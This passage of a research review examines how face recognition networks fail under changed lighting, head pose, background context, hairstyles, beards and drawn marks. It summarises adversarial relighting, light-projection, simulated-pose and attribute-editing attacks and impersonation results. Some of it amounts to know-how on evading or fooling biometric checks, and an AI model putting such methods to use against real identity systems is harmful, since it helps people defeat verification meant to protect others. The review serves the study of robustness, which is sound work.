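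### One volunteer and a real lamp

Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce lighting found by computer search with a real bulb. They photographed a volunteer in natural light and computed lighting that would disrupt recognition of the face in that photograph. A robotic arm then moved the bulb until the lighting estimated from the camera image matched the computed lighting as closely as possible, and the camera took a new picture.

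FaceNet's similarity between the volunteer's reference photograph and the original picture was 0.7099. It fell to 0.3107 for the simulated relighting and to 0.5896 for the photograph under the real lamp. The real lamp lowered the similarity about 30% as much as the simulation did.

A single bulb can only approximate a lighting pattern described by nine numbers. Real light also casts hard shadows and leaves highlights on skin, which the matte model leaves out. Either difference could explain why the simulation overstated the effect.

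The paper also gives no match threshold for this trial, so it is unclear whether the real lamp changed any decision. A similarity of 0.59 would still count as a match at all four thresholds that Parlayıcı and colleagues measured, although those may not suit this network. Because the trial had only one volunteer, it shows that a lamp can lower the score, but not how often it would cause a false reject.

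A projector can do more than a lamp to make recognition fail, but it does so with an engineered pattern that ordinary room lighting would not produce by accident. Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, computed such a pattern from photographs of the attacker and the target and projected it onto the attacker's face. They tested two open-source systems and a commercial one with 50 people and found the systems vulnerable.

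### Turning a simulated head

Rotating a head in a photograph is harder than changing the lighting, because the photograph doesn't show the far side of the face. *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* avoids this problem by using a three-dimensional face model built from 3,800 head scans. The researchers choose numbers for head shape and skin texture, then render the same artificial person from the front and from another angle. Both images are guaranteed to show the same identity, and everything except the angle can stay fixed.

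Their first experiment resembles the one by Kortylewski and colleagues on missing head angles, but the networks learned from real photographs. The researchers trained one network on all of CASIA-WebFace, about 491,000 pictures. They trained a second without the pictures in which the head turned far to one side, and a third without those in which it turned far to the other side. They then compared frontal and turned views of 25 artificial people.

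At full profile on the side missing from its training set, the second network's similarity score was 0.18 below the fully trained network's. The third network, which had trained on that side, scored only 0.01 below. On the other side, the third network scored 0.16 below and the second 0.10 below. The second network therefore lost accuracy on both sides, but more on the side missing from its training set. All three networks scored nearly the same on frontal faces.

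This comparison isolates the effect of training better than a simple test on profiles could. A profile hides half of the face, which makes recognition harder for any network, but the three networks received the same test images, so the hidden half cannot explain the differences between them. The relighting experiment lacks this control because Zhang and colleagues did not train networks with and without particular kinds of light.

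### Searching for people whom a turned head defeats

The researchers next looked for artificial people whose frontal and profile views a normally trained network would fail to match. In each round, their search draws a batch of simulator settings from a bell-shaped distribution, renders the faces, measures the similarity of each pair and shifts the centre of the distribution towards the settings with the lowest scores. The search needs only the network's outputs, and it stops when a pair falls below the match threshold or after 200 rounds.

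In one test, researchers fixed the angles at frontal and profile and searched over 30 numbers that set the face's shape and texture. The network, trained with the ArcFace loss, matched the two views for 99 of 100 randomly generated people, but the search found a failure in 64 of 100 runs. The average similarity was 0.518 for the random people and 0.263 for the faces the search produced, and the threshold for a match was 0.298.

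This search varies the person, not the pose, but each failure is a person the network does not recognise when only their head has turned. Many of these faces had features that look different from the front and from the side, such as a long nose or a tucked-in jaw. Very pale or dark skin and facial asymmetry also recurred.

The larger test, with the 62 parameters mentioned earlier, used four networks and let the head turn by up to 90° to either side and tilt by up to 22.5°. The networks matched at least 99.8% of pairs when the values were drawn uniformly at random. The paper reports "accuracies" of 34% to 58% when the search chose the values.

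These two sets of percentages measure different things. The random-test figure is the share of single pairs that the network matched, while the search figure is the share of runs that ended without a failure after up to 200 rounds. For one network, the search found 51 failures in 12,587 rounds, or about four per thousand, while random sampling found one in 1,000. The search's failure rate was therefore about four times as high, but this ratio is uncertain because it depends on a single random failure. If each round rendered several faces, the search's advantage per rendered face is smaller.

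All four networks had scored between 98.85% and 99.1% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, the standard test of the time, so that test did not reveal these failures. The simulator could also have changed the lighting, but the researchers did not include lighting in the search.

The researchers did not establish that the simulated faces that fail would also fail as real photographs. The experiment with removed pictures shows that a weakness from real training data appears on simulated faces. Testing the reverse would require a real person who closely resembles a failing simulated face, and the researchers consider such a person almost impossible to find because faces differ in so many ways. They regard head pose as one of the more reliable features for applying simulated results to real faces, because software can measure it in real photographs too.

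### Pose among other edited attributes

In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) used more realistic faces, generated by StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of 512 numbers into a picture of a person who does not exist. Earlier research had found directions in this 512-dimensional space that each change one visible property of the face. Pérez and colleagues used five, for pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses.

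If δᵢ is the change to attribute i and bᵢ its largest permitted value, a combination of changes had to satisfy

Σᵢ (δᵢ / bᵢ)² ≤ 1

If pose changes by its full limit, the other attributes cannot change at all, while a pose change of half the limit uses a quarter of the total change allowed. The researchers set the limits by judging, from many generated faces, how far each attribute could move before the person seemed to change. They did not check these judgements with a panel of viewers, and they acknowledge some failures, especially with children's faces and with pictures that StyleGAN had generated badly.

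The search follows the network's gradient for ten steps from each of ten random starting points. The network had to identify each altered face by matching it with its original in a gallery of 100,000 artificial people, so an error means that another person's picture was a better match. Of 5,000 attacked faces, ArcFace still identified 84.9% correctly, and two versions of FaceNet identified 76.9% and 71.0%.

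Accuracy also depends heavily on how hard one searches. In a separate series of trials, ArcFace got 99.2% right after a one-step search from one starting point, and 83.0% after 20 steps from each of 20 starting points. Pérez and colleagues report that accuracy fell from about 85% with 5,000 people in the gallery to about 70% with a million, since a larger gallery is more likely to contain somebody who resembles the altered face.

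To see which attributes caused the errors, the researchers measured how much of its budget the search used on each one. It used the largest share on eyeglasses for all three networks. For ArcFace, pose came second, followed by age, smile and gender. For the two FaceNet versions, age came second, and pose was not clearly ahead of gender and smile.

This ranking does not show that pose alone can cause a failure, because the search changed all five attributes together. The ranking also depends on limits that the researchers chose by eye, and a looser limit for pose might have moved pose up. Another problem is that glasses partly cover the eyes. The result for pose suggests that modest turns of the head contribute to errors, particularly in ArcFace.

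### What a certificate can guarantee

Failures can exist even when a search finds none. Pérez and colleagues tried a second search method, meant to find the smallest change that fools the network. It found a change that worked for each of the 5,000 faces, but for ArcFace only three of these changes were within the budget. Their first method had found about 750 failures within the budget, so the second missed nearly all of them.

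For this reason they also tried certification, a mathematical proof that no change up to a certain size alters the answer. Their technique, randomised smoothing, replaces the network with an averaged version. It makes many random changes to the five attributes, runs the network on each altered face and averages the probabilities it assigns to every person. If the most likely person has an average probability of p_A and the runner-up has p_B, the averaged answer stays the same for every change δ that satisfies

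√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ) ≤ ½ [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The left side is the size of the change in standard deviations of the random noise, and Σ describes the spread of that noise. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the right side is 1.28, so the guarantee covers every change of up to 1.28 standard deviations. If p_A is 0.6 and p_B is 0.4, the guarantee only covers changes of up to 0.25 standard deviations.

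On 500 faces, very few of the guarantees covered the whole budget. A missing guarantee means only that the method could not prove safety, so Pérez and colleagues' conclusion that stronger attacks could fool the networks does not follow.

The method's test is also hard to pass. In one of the settings tried, the standard deviation of the noise for each attribute equals that attribute's limit. With five independent attributes, only about 4% of the random variants then satisfy the budget, and the rest may look like a different person. To certify the whole budget, the network would still have to give the original person an average probability of about 84% across all the variants, if the runner-up had the remaining 16%. A network could therefore fall short of 84% without making any errors inside the budget.

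Even a strong certificate would apply only to the averaged classifier and to changes StyleGAN can produce, not to the original network on a photograph from a real camera.

### Is an edited attribute enough by itself?

In the experiments described so far, the search directly controlled a feature such as light or pose. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) instead combined an ordinary edit with a much freer search. It used StarGAN, an image-editing network, to change one of 17 attributes, such as hair colour, pale skin or a slightly open mouth, in real CelebA photographs. The goal was impersonation, so each edited photograph had to match one particular stranger.

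The plain edits almost never succeeded. At a threshold that allows 0.1% false accepts, at least one of the 17 edits worked for at most four of 1,280 people (0.31%). At stricter thresholds, none worked. Searching over a single number that controls the edit's strength did no better.

Qiu and colleagues then mixed the original and the edited picture inside StarGAN, with a separate weight for each entry in one of its internal layers. By optimising these weights, they reached 100% success when success with any one of the 17 attributes counted. The result looks like a change of hair colour, but its effect comes from a finely computed pattern that dyeing the person's hair could not reproduce. When viewers had to choose which looked more reasonable, the original or the altered picture, they chose the altered one in 39% of trials at the strictest setting, where 50% would mean that they could not tell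 the difference.

At most 0.5% of Qiu and colleagues' altered pictures fooled a network other than the one they were computed for, at a threshold for 0.01% false accepts. But Zhang and colleagues' relit pictures reduced the accuracy of all three networks by similar amounts. Their search adjusts only nine numbers, so it has little room to exploit the details of one network. The comparison is not exact, because making a face match a chosen stranger is harder than making it fail to match the right person, and Qiu and colleagues did not test whether the plain edits would cause false rejects.

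### Evidence from real photographs

The clearest result for pose in real photographs comes from a standard test that Qiu and colleagues ran on their four networks before attacking them. The test, Celebrities in Frontal-Profile, contains ten frontal and four profile pictures of each of 500 people. The networks correctly classified 99.2% to 99.6% of frontal pairs as the same person or different people, but only 90.2% to 95.1% of frontal-profile pairs, so their error rates were 11 to 17 times higher when one picture was a profile.

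No one searched for images that would fool the network, so ordinary profiles cause many errors by themselves. The pictures in a pair with a profile may also differ in light or expression, but so may those in a frontal pair. The test cannot separate the effect of hiding half the face from the effect of training, though Qiu and colleagues note that most training sets contain very few profiles.

These networks, like the others above, date from before 2025, so their error rates should be treated as historical. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) notes that most recent systems score close to 100% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which makes it little help in comparing current networks. One successor, Cross-Pose LFW, pairs the same photographs differently so that head angles vary more.

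*LFD* (2026) examines face recognition with a lensless camera, which records a blurred pattern that software must turn back into a picture. Extreme profiles gave a noticeably lower AUC than frontal faces, which agrees with the older results on pose. Changes of expression, and even sunglasses, made little difference. Light from all sides improved the reconstructed pictures, and too little light caused a loss of information. But with such a camera, bad light can spoil the reconstruction before the recognition network receives the image, so the lighting result is weak evidence about ordinary cameras.

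Tests under working conditions are more realistic but harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues describe scenario evaluations, for example at airport boarding gates, in which lighting, device position and image quality affect the result as well as the algorithm. The NIST figures for border kiosks have the same limitation. Travellers may look down, stand in poor light or move, and the overall error rate does not separate these causes.

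## Does the network recognise the face or what surrounds it?

Light and head angle change how the face looks, but backgrounds, clothes and most hair lie outside the face, so a face recognition system could in principle ignore them. Networks trained for face recognition come fairly close to ignoring them. General image networks, which some people use on faces, respond much more to the surroundings.

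These general networks, or image encoders, turn any picture into an embedding. CLIP learned by matching pictures with text, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures without labels, and SSCD learned to detect edited copies of a picture. None of them was trained to tell people apart.

*From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) compares these four encoders with ArcFace and AdaFace. The researchers work for Persona Identities, a company that verifies people's identities online. They explain that such companies look for pictures with similar backgrounds to detect fraud, and that privacy rules often keep them from using face recognition for this. Persona would therefore benefit from a finding that general encoders respond strongly to the background but barely identify people.

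### How much identity each embedding holds

George and colleagues took 20 photographs each of 480 people from CelebA, and did the same with VGGFace2. For each network, they trained a linear projection to extract any identity information in its embedding. They trained it on 320 people, used another 80 to set the threshold for 0.01% false accepts, and tested it on the remaining 80. The table gives the share of genuine pairs accepted when the projection was trained on 16 photographs per person.

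| Network | Training goal | CelebA | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Face recognition | 94.0% | 79.6% |
| AdaFace | Face recognition | 94.2% | 66.1% |
| CLIP | Matching pictures and text | 19.8% | 14.1% |
| SSCD | Detecting copies | 9.8% | 4.5% |
| DINOv3 | Learning without labels | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| DINOv2 | Learning without labels | 5.7% | 1.6% |

The CelebA test had only about 6,400 impostor pairs, so a single false accept already exceeds the 0.01% target. The figures for CLIP are also unstable. The paper gives CLIP 7.3% on CelebA and 7.1% on VGGFace2 in another table, for what appears to be the same test with fewer repetitions. But the gap between CLIP and the face networks is much larger than the difference between the two tables. AdaFace's low rate on VGGFace2 probably comes from the linear projection, because AdaFace reached 88.8% and ArcFace 89.3% when a small neural network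 replaced the projection.

The researchers also tried four published methods for reconstructing a face from its embedding. Face networks accepted 67% to 100% of the reconstructions from ArcFace embeddings as the right person, depending on the method, but at most 9% of those from the general encoders' embeddings. At least one method relied on a model of ArcFace's embeddings, which gave ArcFace reconstructions an advantage.

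### Three measures of face against context

These rates do not show which part of the picture the identity information comes from. CLIP could reach 20% by using the face or by using a hairstyle that a person keeps for years. George and colleagues devised three measures that separate the face from its context. They first cropped every picture so that the box around the face filled about a third of the image, because covering the face would otherwise remove more of a close portrait than of a wide shot.

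The face importance index (FII) compares two kinds of blur. The researchers blur an ellipse over the face in both pictures of a pair and record how far the similarity falls. They then restore the face and blur a ring of equal area around the ellipse instead. If s is the original similarity, s_face the similarity with both faces blurred and s_ring the similarity with both rings blurred, then

FII = (s − s_face) − (s − s_ring) = s_ring − s_face

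Suppose, with invented numbers, that the similarity is 0.60 with the rings blurred and 0.25 with the faces blurred. The index is then 0.35. A positive index means the face matters more than the ring, and a negative one means the reverse.

The paper misleadingly calls the ring "background". It gives the ellipse's axes as 1.2 times the distance between the eyes and 1.3 times the distance from the eyes to the mouth. If these are half-axes, the ellipse covers roughly the whole face, and the ring falls mostly on hair, ears and neck. If they are full axes, the ring falls on the cheeks and brow, and even the pupils lie outside the ellipse. In both cases, we can learn little from the index about the scene behind the person.

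The other two measures use sets of three pictures. The first is the query, and the second shows the same person in a different setting. To make the third, software replaces the face in the query with a stranger's and leaves everything else unchanged. The replacement worked for 23,254 of 23,728 pictures, and fewer than 2% of the results showed minor visible flaws.

The context preference index (CPI) is the share of queries that are at least as similar to the face-swapped picture as to the other picture of the same person. It ranges from 0, when every query is closer to the same person, to 1, when every query is at least as close to the same setting. The researchers calculate the CPI at six levels of blur, applied to the faces in all three pictures. They also report ΔCPI, which is the CPI at the strongest blur minus the CPI without blur.

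To measure the background revelation threshold (B*), the researchers keep the face sharp and gradually uncover the background. B* is the smallest share of background at which the face-swapped picture becomes at least as similar to the query as the picture of the same person, taken as the median over all sets of three. A value near 1 means that the face outweighs the background even when all of it is visible, and a value near 0 means that almost no background is enough to outweigh the face. The measure is coarse because they tried only five levels of background.

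### Face networks follow the face

On VGGFace2, ArcFace and AdaFace had a positive face importance index and a B* close to 1. CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SSCD had an index of about 0 and a B* close to 0. George and colleagues, who call the B* measure the stress test, conclude that the face dominates in ArcFace and AdaFace, and that context dominates in the other four models under that test.

The qualification matters because an index of 0 means that the face and the ring count about equally. Context dominated the general encoders only when a test set the same person against the same setting. That test is very demanding because, apart from the face, the swapped picture is the query itself, with the same clothes, hair, light and camera angle. Two ordinary photographs taken in one room would share much less. George and colleagues call the test "extreme by construction". For SSCD, matching the two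 pictures is the right answer, since one is an edited copy of the other.

The blur test is harder to interpret. The paper reports a ΔCPI of 1.0 for the general encoders and describes this as "context-only". But a change of 1.0 would mean that every query was closer to the same person when the faces were sharp and closer to the same setting under the strongest blur. This contradicts a B* near 0, which means that queries are closer to the same setting even when the faces are sharp. The paper may have mistakenly reported the level of the index instead of the change.

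George and colleagues also tried to remove identity from the general encoders. They averaged each person's embeddings, found the directions in which these averages differ most, and deleted between 192 and 256 of those directions. The value of 1.0 fell to between 0.35 and 0.41, which the researchers read as a shift away from context. This is surprising, because losing identity information would seem to make an encoder depend even more on context. A possible explanation is that the deletion removed some context along with the face, since a person's average embedding also contains whatever that person's photographs have in common, such as a hairstyle or a usual setting.

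### Some surroundings help

Sony and colleagues measured how the surroundings of a face affect recognition accuracy. In their test on Labeled Faces in the Wild, ArcFace and AdaFace did badly on pictures with background. The test also included general models and an intermediate crop. The table gives the share of genuine pairs accepted at a false accept rate of 0.01%.

| Network | 112 × 112 | 160 × 160 | 250 × 250 |
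|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 64.97% | 76.83% | 81.73% |
| CLIP | 63.49% | 68.97% | 70.68% |
| BLIP2 | 78.85% | 82.04% | 41.92% |
| ArcFace | 98.86% | 99.14% | 32.88% |
| AdaFace, smaller training set | 98.99% | 99.24% | 56.22% |
| AdaFace, larger training set | 99.09% | 99.27% | 77.31% |

OpenCLIP, an openly available counterpart of CLIP, improved with each wider crop, rejecting 35% of genuine pairs on the tightest crop and 18% on the widest, which includes ears, hair and shoulders. BLIP2, also trained on pictures and text, improved at first and then lost half of its accuracy. Sony and colleagues suggest that too much background makes some models rely less on the features that identify a person.

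The face networks also improved slightly on the intermediate crop before their performance fell. The unfamiliar framing may have caused that fall, rather than the background, so it does not contradict George and colleagues' finding that the face dominates in ArcFace.

Part of OpenCLIP's gain could come from how the test counts pairs. Labeled Faces in the Wild has about 2.3 photographs per person. If every person had about that many, there would be fewer than 10,000 genuine pairs, but Sony and colleagues used all 242,257. Most of these pairs must therefore come from a few people with very many photographs. If those people often appear in similar clothes or at the same events, a wider crop helps to match their photographs but may not help with other people's.

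Results on tight crops also depend on the test. CLIP accepted 63% of genuine pairs on Labeled Faces in the Wild but only 31% on a subset of WebFace42M, a much larger collection. George and colleagues' rates of 14% to 20% are lower still, though they used a smaller version of CLIP and different pictures.

Sony and colleagues then combined AdaFace's similarity scores with those of a general model. At one false accept in a million, adding BLIP2 raised AdaFace's rate from 72.6% to 83.3% on IJB-B, a set of difficult photographs and video frames. The faces in that set are tightly cropped, so the gain probably does not come from the background. On IJB-S, another difficult set, adding BLIP2 helped only a little, and adding CLIP lowered AdaFace's rate from 87.4% to 66.1%.

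### Surroundings in the training pictures

Context can also help during training. Banerjee, Scheirer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Analyzing the Impact of Shape & Context on the Face Recognition Performance*. They took ResNet-50, a common network at the time, already trained on VGGFace2, and trained it further on 111,276 real photographs and the same number of computer-generated ones, with 1,452 people in each set.

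The two versions differed only in the generated half, where everything outside the face was either black or filled in with a forehead, hair, neck, clothes and background. The researchers did this with two rendering methods, one that showed the faces of real people in photographs from new angles and one that created artificial people.

With both methods, the network trained on pictures with context did better on IJB-B. The paper shows this only as curves, without giving the size of the gain. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra information and variety in the pictures, which they think makes the network less likely to memorise its training data.

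Information about the person does not seem to be the main reason, because a separate network had invented the artificial people's hair and surroundings from the face alone. These pixels could hardly teach anything true about how hair or clothing identifies someone. A simpler explanation is that faces on a black background do not look like the test photographs, and filling in the background made the training pictures more realistic. In that case, the network may have learned to cope with surroundings without relying on them. Banerjee and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether the network relies on surroundings or only copes with them.

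Earlier studies found that looser crops in both training and testing improved verification, especially at low false accept rates. People also rely heavily on what surrounds a face when poor light or an obstruction makes the face itself uninformative.

### Why useful context can still be exploited

Context improves accuracy if it is more similar in genuine pairs than in impostor pairs. That depends on how people normally look and where others photograph them, and a person can change it by altering their own appearance.

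Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hair looks alike in 60% of genuine pairs and 10% of impostor pairs. Similar hair then multiplies the odds that a pair is genuine by 60/10 = 6, and different hair multiplies them by 40/90, or about 0.44. A system that weighs hair this way makes the best use of it on ordinary photographs.

If an impostor copies the target's haircut, the system still multiplies the odds of a match by 6. The correct factor would be 60/100 = 0.6, because the hair always looks alike among impostors who do this. Someone who wants to avoid recognition can get a different haircut, which changes the factor from 6 to 0.44 and makes the odds of a match about 13 times lower. In both cases, the system applies a statistic that is correct for ordinary pairs to a pair that somebody has arranged.

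A face can also be imitated, but a haircut or a coat is much easier to copy than the distance between someone's eyes. Features that other people can easily copy therefore deserve less weight than their accuracy on ordinary photographs suggests.

George and colleagues tested an extreme case by putting a stranger's face into the target's exact surroundings. The surroundings usually outweighed the face for the general encoders, but not for the face networks ArcFace and AdaFace. The risk is therefore greatest where someone uses a general encoder to identify people, or adds its score to that of a face network. The experiment does not show how often a real impostor in a copied outfit would succeed, because a real impostor could not reproduce every pixel outside the face.

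### Hair

Although these tests count hair as part of the context, it belongs to the person and often stays the same for years, but it is also easy to change.

Bui-Huynh, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Modality Dual Face—Hair Retrieval*, examined this question while building a system that finds pictures of a given person with a given hairstyle. They plotted CLIP embeddings of 30 people in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar embeddings close together. When each person appeared with one hairstyle, the embeddings formed a tight, separate cluster for each person. With several hairstyles per person, the clusters spread out, and those of some people with similar hair overlapped.

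This fits the other evidence on CLIP, but it is a visual impression, not a measured effect. The pictures are also not controlled pairs, because photographs of a person with different hairstyles usually come from different days, so clothes, light and make-up may have changed too.

Unlike a beard, head hair mostly falls outside a tight crop. Bui-Huynh and colleagues describe ArcFace, which they gave aligned face crops, as "largely hairstyle-invariant". In *Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts*, Goyal, Qian and colleagues (2025) say that when face recognition is used to score image generators that imitate a particular person, the scores capture the cropped face but not the head or hair. They therefore also had a language model judge the overall likeness.

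The two scores sometimes ranked generators differently. A generator called PuLID scored 0.774 with FaceNet and 4.28 with the language model, while a simpler one scored 0.715 with FaceNet and 4.79 with the language model. Differences in hair and head shape could explain this, but so could errors by the language model. Goyal and colleagues did not test this by changing only the hair.

A result from Bui-Huynh and colleagues suggests that hair has some effect on ArcFace's embeddings. They ran 1,725 searches in which the correct answer was another picture of the same person with the same hairstyle, and ArcFace ranked such a picture first in 84.0% of them. If hair had no effect, ArcFace should rank pictures of the person with other hairstyles first just as readily.

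The 84% would mean little if most pictures of each person showed the same hairstyle. The paper's main benchmark gives a rough comparison. After the researchers removed query pictures that closely resembled the correct answers, a search by face alone ranked the right person with the right hairstyle first in only 6.5% to 7.8% of cases. The large difference suggests that pictures with the same hairstyle are closer together in ArcFace's embeddings. However, the two sets of searches differ, and pictures with the same hairstyle may come from one occasion, with the same lighting and expression.

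The researchers also trained a small network on top of ArcFace's embeddings to separate hairstyles, which raised the rate from 84.0% to 87.5%. The embeddings therefore probably contain some information about the hair or something that changes with it. A fringe or a low hairline can remain visible in a tight crop.

### Is tight cropping the reason?

Sony and colleagues attribute the face networks' behaviour to training on tight crops. A network that has rarely seen backgrounds cannot learn to identify people by them, and may fail when one appears. Goyal and colleagues also cite cropping to explain why face recognition scores do not reflect hair.

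The explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly. Face networks differ from general encoders in their training goal as well as their crops. Bui-Huynh and colleagues attribute ArcFace's behaviour to that goal, which is to identify the person regardless of hairstyle and background. If a training set shows the same person with many hairstyles, a network has to give those pictures similar embeddings even when the hair is fully visible.

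The crop also cannot fully explain the failures on wide pictures. Sony and colleagues tested two versions of AdaFace with the same design, and the one trained on more data did much better on the widest pictures. The extra data evidently made the network more tolerant of unfamiliar framing.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by training one network design twice on the same people, once with tight crops and once with loose ones, and comparing the two networks on George and colleagues' three measures. The network trained on loose crops should depend noticeably more on context if the crop is responsible, while the face should dominate in both networks if the training goal is responsible.

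## Can facial hair, make-up or simple marks change the decision?

Cropping an image tightly around the face can remove the background, but it leaves beards, moustaches and most make-up. A beard also hides part of the face that the network should use for recognition. When a beard causes an error, the network may have learned a shortcut, or it may have failed because less of the face was visible.

A full beard can cause both false rejects and false accepts in identity verification, while ordinary make-up has a small effect. The largest effects of drawn marks appear in a different task, age verification, where drawn stubble leads some models to classify a child as at least 13.

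### Lines and coverings in 2018

The black lines and the band across the eyes described earlier come from a 2018 experiment by Goswami and colleagues. They compared five systems, four that used neural networks and a commercial program without deep learning. The photographs came from two public databases, MEDS (858 frontal pictures of 518 people) and PaSC (4,688 frontal pictures of 293 people). For each kind of change, they altered a random half of the pictures and recomputed all the scores.

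Besides the lines and the band, they tested a beard-like covering over the lower face, placed using the face outline and the positions of the nose and mouth. The table gives the share of genuine pairs accepted at a 1% false accept rate.

| System | MEDS, unaltered | MEDS, lines | MEDS, covering | PaSC, unaltered | PaSC, lines | PaSC, covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 24.1% | 20.9% | 24.8% | 40.3% | 24.3% | 6.2% |
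| OpenFace | 66.7% | 49.5% | 48.2% | 39.4% | 10.1% | 22.6% |
| VGG-Face | 78.4% | 50.3% | 47.7% | 54.3% | 3.2% | 24.0% |
| LightCNN | 89.3% | 80.1% | 70.7% | 60.1% | 24.6% | 38.1% |
| L-CSSE | 89.1% | 81.9% | 70.5% | 61.2% | 43.1% | 39.8% |

VGG-Face had the worst result, falling from 54.3% to 3.2% on PaSC, a drop of 51.1 percentage points. The researchers give this drop as 28.1 points in their text, but that is the figure for MEDS. They probably read it from the wrong half of their table.

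As with the band across the eyes, the rate fell below what the unaltered pairs alone would have given (here about 14%) at the old threshold, so the lines probably also made VGG-Face give pairs of strangers higher similarity scores.

All five systems are long out of date, and the covering is only a rough stand-in for a beard.

### Why a covering does not prove a shortcut

The covering cut VGG-Face's rate on MEDS from 78.4% to 47.7%, but it hid the mouth, chin and jaw, so the drop may come from lost evidence, as with sunglasses. In all five systems and on both databases, the band across the eyes lowered the rate more than the covering did. This suggests the eye region carries more of the evidence, which is not a fault in the network.

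A better test compares pairs in which both faces have the same covering with pairs in which neither does. If the covering only hides information, two pictures of one man should match less well when his chin is hidden in both. If the network treats the covering as a feature of the person, those two pictures may match as well as before, and pictures of two different men with the same covering may match too often. Goswami and colleagues did not report results by type of pair, but later researchers did, using real beards.

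### Real beards

In *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias*, Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues (2023) trained software to mark the facial hair in a photograph and used it to measure how much of the picture a beard covers. They applied it to about 91,500 photographs from MORPH, a collection taken under controlled conditions like those for identity cards, and used ArcFace and AdaFace to compare the faces.

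They set separate thresholds for African-American and Caucasian men, choosing each so that one in 10,000 impostor pairs overall would be falsely accepted. They then counted false accepts among men whose pictures they had not used to set the thresholds. In the table, a large beard covers at least 10% of the picture in the mixed pairs and at least 15% when both men have one.

| Two different men | African-American, false accepts per 10,000 | Caucasian, false accepts per 10,000 |
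|---|---|---|
| Both shaven | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| One shaven, one with a large beard | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Both with a large beard | 3.6 | 10.0 |

The system was nearly eight times as likely to wrongly match two Caucasian men when both had large beards as when both were clean-shaven. The error rate for bearded pairs was still only one in 1,000, but an operator who had set the threshold for one in 10,000 would expect fewer errors.

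Among genuine pairs, a beard in only one picture lowered the similarity, and a larger beard lowered it more. For Caucasian men, the average similarity was 0.67 when one picture was shaven and the other showed a large beard, and 0.74 when both showed a large beard. Pairs with two large beards had scores close to those of pairs with two shaven faces, or higher.

Hidden evidence alone does not easily explain this, since large beards hide the chin in both photographs. The network apparently also uses the beard itself, such as its outline or texture. Much of that information does help identify people, because a man with a large beard often still has it a month later. Photographs with the same beard may also have been taken closer together in time, which would make them more similar for other reasons.

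A man can cause a false reject by growing or shaving a beard, intentionally or not. Ozturk and colleagues point out that border officers can ask a traveller to take off a mask but cannot reasonably ask him to shave.

*Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023) found that ArcFace wrongly matched pairs of men with chin beards 1.5 to 2.4 times as often as pairs with one chin-bearded and one shaven man, depending on the demographic group. But in one of the four groups, it wrongly matched pairs with a chin beard and a fuller beard more often than pairs with two chin beards, so a difference in beard area does not always lower the score. *Facial Hair Area in Face Recognition Across Demographics* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) found that hair in the moustache area affects accuracy more than a beard does, even though it covers less of the face.

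### A test set made of difficult beards

*Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called Hadrian, built from MORPH photographs. Each of its 3,000 genuine pairs shows the same man clean-shaven and with a full beard, and each of its 3,000 impostor pairs shows two different men with full beards. As in the worked example in the first section, the misleading feature differs in the genuine pairs and matches in the impostor pairs. The researchers limited the age difference in genuine pairs to five years and checked the pairs by hand.

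Fifteen networks averaged 92.6% correct decisions on Hadrian and 99.8% on random pairs from the same collection, so their error rate was about 40 times as high on Hadrian. Both tests used the same controlled lighting and grey background, so these cannot explain the difference. But the random pairs included women, so the tests differ in more than beards.

The 7.4% error rate is also unlikely to hold for bearded men in general. One of the 15 networks, ArcFace trained on the Glint360K dataset, had a 4.3% error rate on Hadrian. In Ozturk and colleagues' 2023 study, a network with the same design and training set had false accept and false reject rates of about 0.005% each over all MORPH pairs, at the threshold where the two rates are equal. Beards may explain part of this gap, but hardly all.

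Wu and colleagues describe drawing candidate pairs at random. But they also report that no network scored above 55% when the same picture could appear in any number of pairs, and a random draw would be unlikely to produce scores that low. The set probably contains harder pairs than the description suggests, so it works better as a stress test than as an estimate of everyday error.

Five of the networks have separate results for African-American and Caucasian men. They were correct on 96% to 98% of the African-American pairs but only 86% to 88% of the Caucasian pairs. This agrees with the 2023 result, in which a shared large beard caused more false accepts among Caucasian men.

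### Do too few beards in training explain the effect?

Facial hair may affect face recognition because training sets contain too few beards. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024) tested this in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced through balancing the training data?* They found 5,000 men with at least 12 shaven and 12 bearded photographs each. They then trained networks on 12 photographs per man, varying the proportion that were bearded, and added the same 60,000 photographs of women each time.

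They measured how far apart the scores of genuine and impostor pairs lie:

d′ = (mean genuine score − mean impostor score) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, and a higher d′ means the sets are better separated. The table gives the results for Caucasian men in MORPH.

| Training pictures of men | Both shaven | One bearded | Both bearded |
|---|---|---|---|
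| All shaven | 5.35 | 4.76 | 5.36 |
| Half shaven, half bearded | 5.34 | 5.00 | 5.65 |
| All bearded | 5.16 | 4.52 | 5.50 |

Balanced training raised d′ for the mixed pairs from 4.76 to 5.00. But it helped at least as much when both men had beards, so the gap between the best and worst types of pair hardly changed (0.60 with shaven pictures only and 0.65 with the balanced set). Increasing the training set from 120,000 to 12 million pictures improved results for every type of pair but widened the differences between them.

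A shortage of bearded pictures is therefore not the main cause. The mixed pairs may be harder because a beard hides the chin in only one of the two pictures, which no training set can change.

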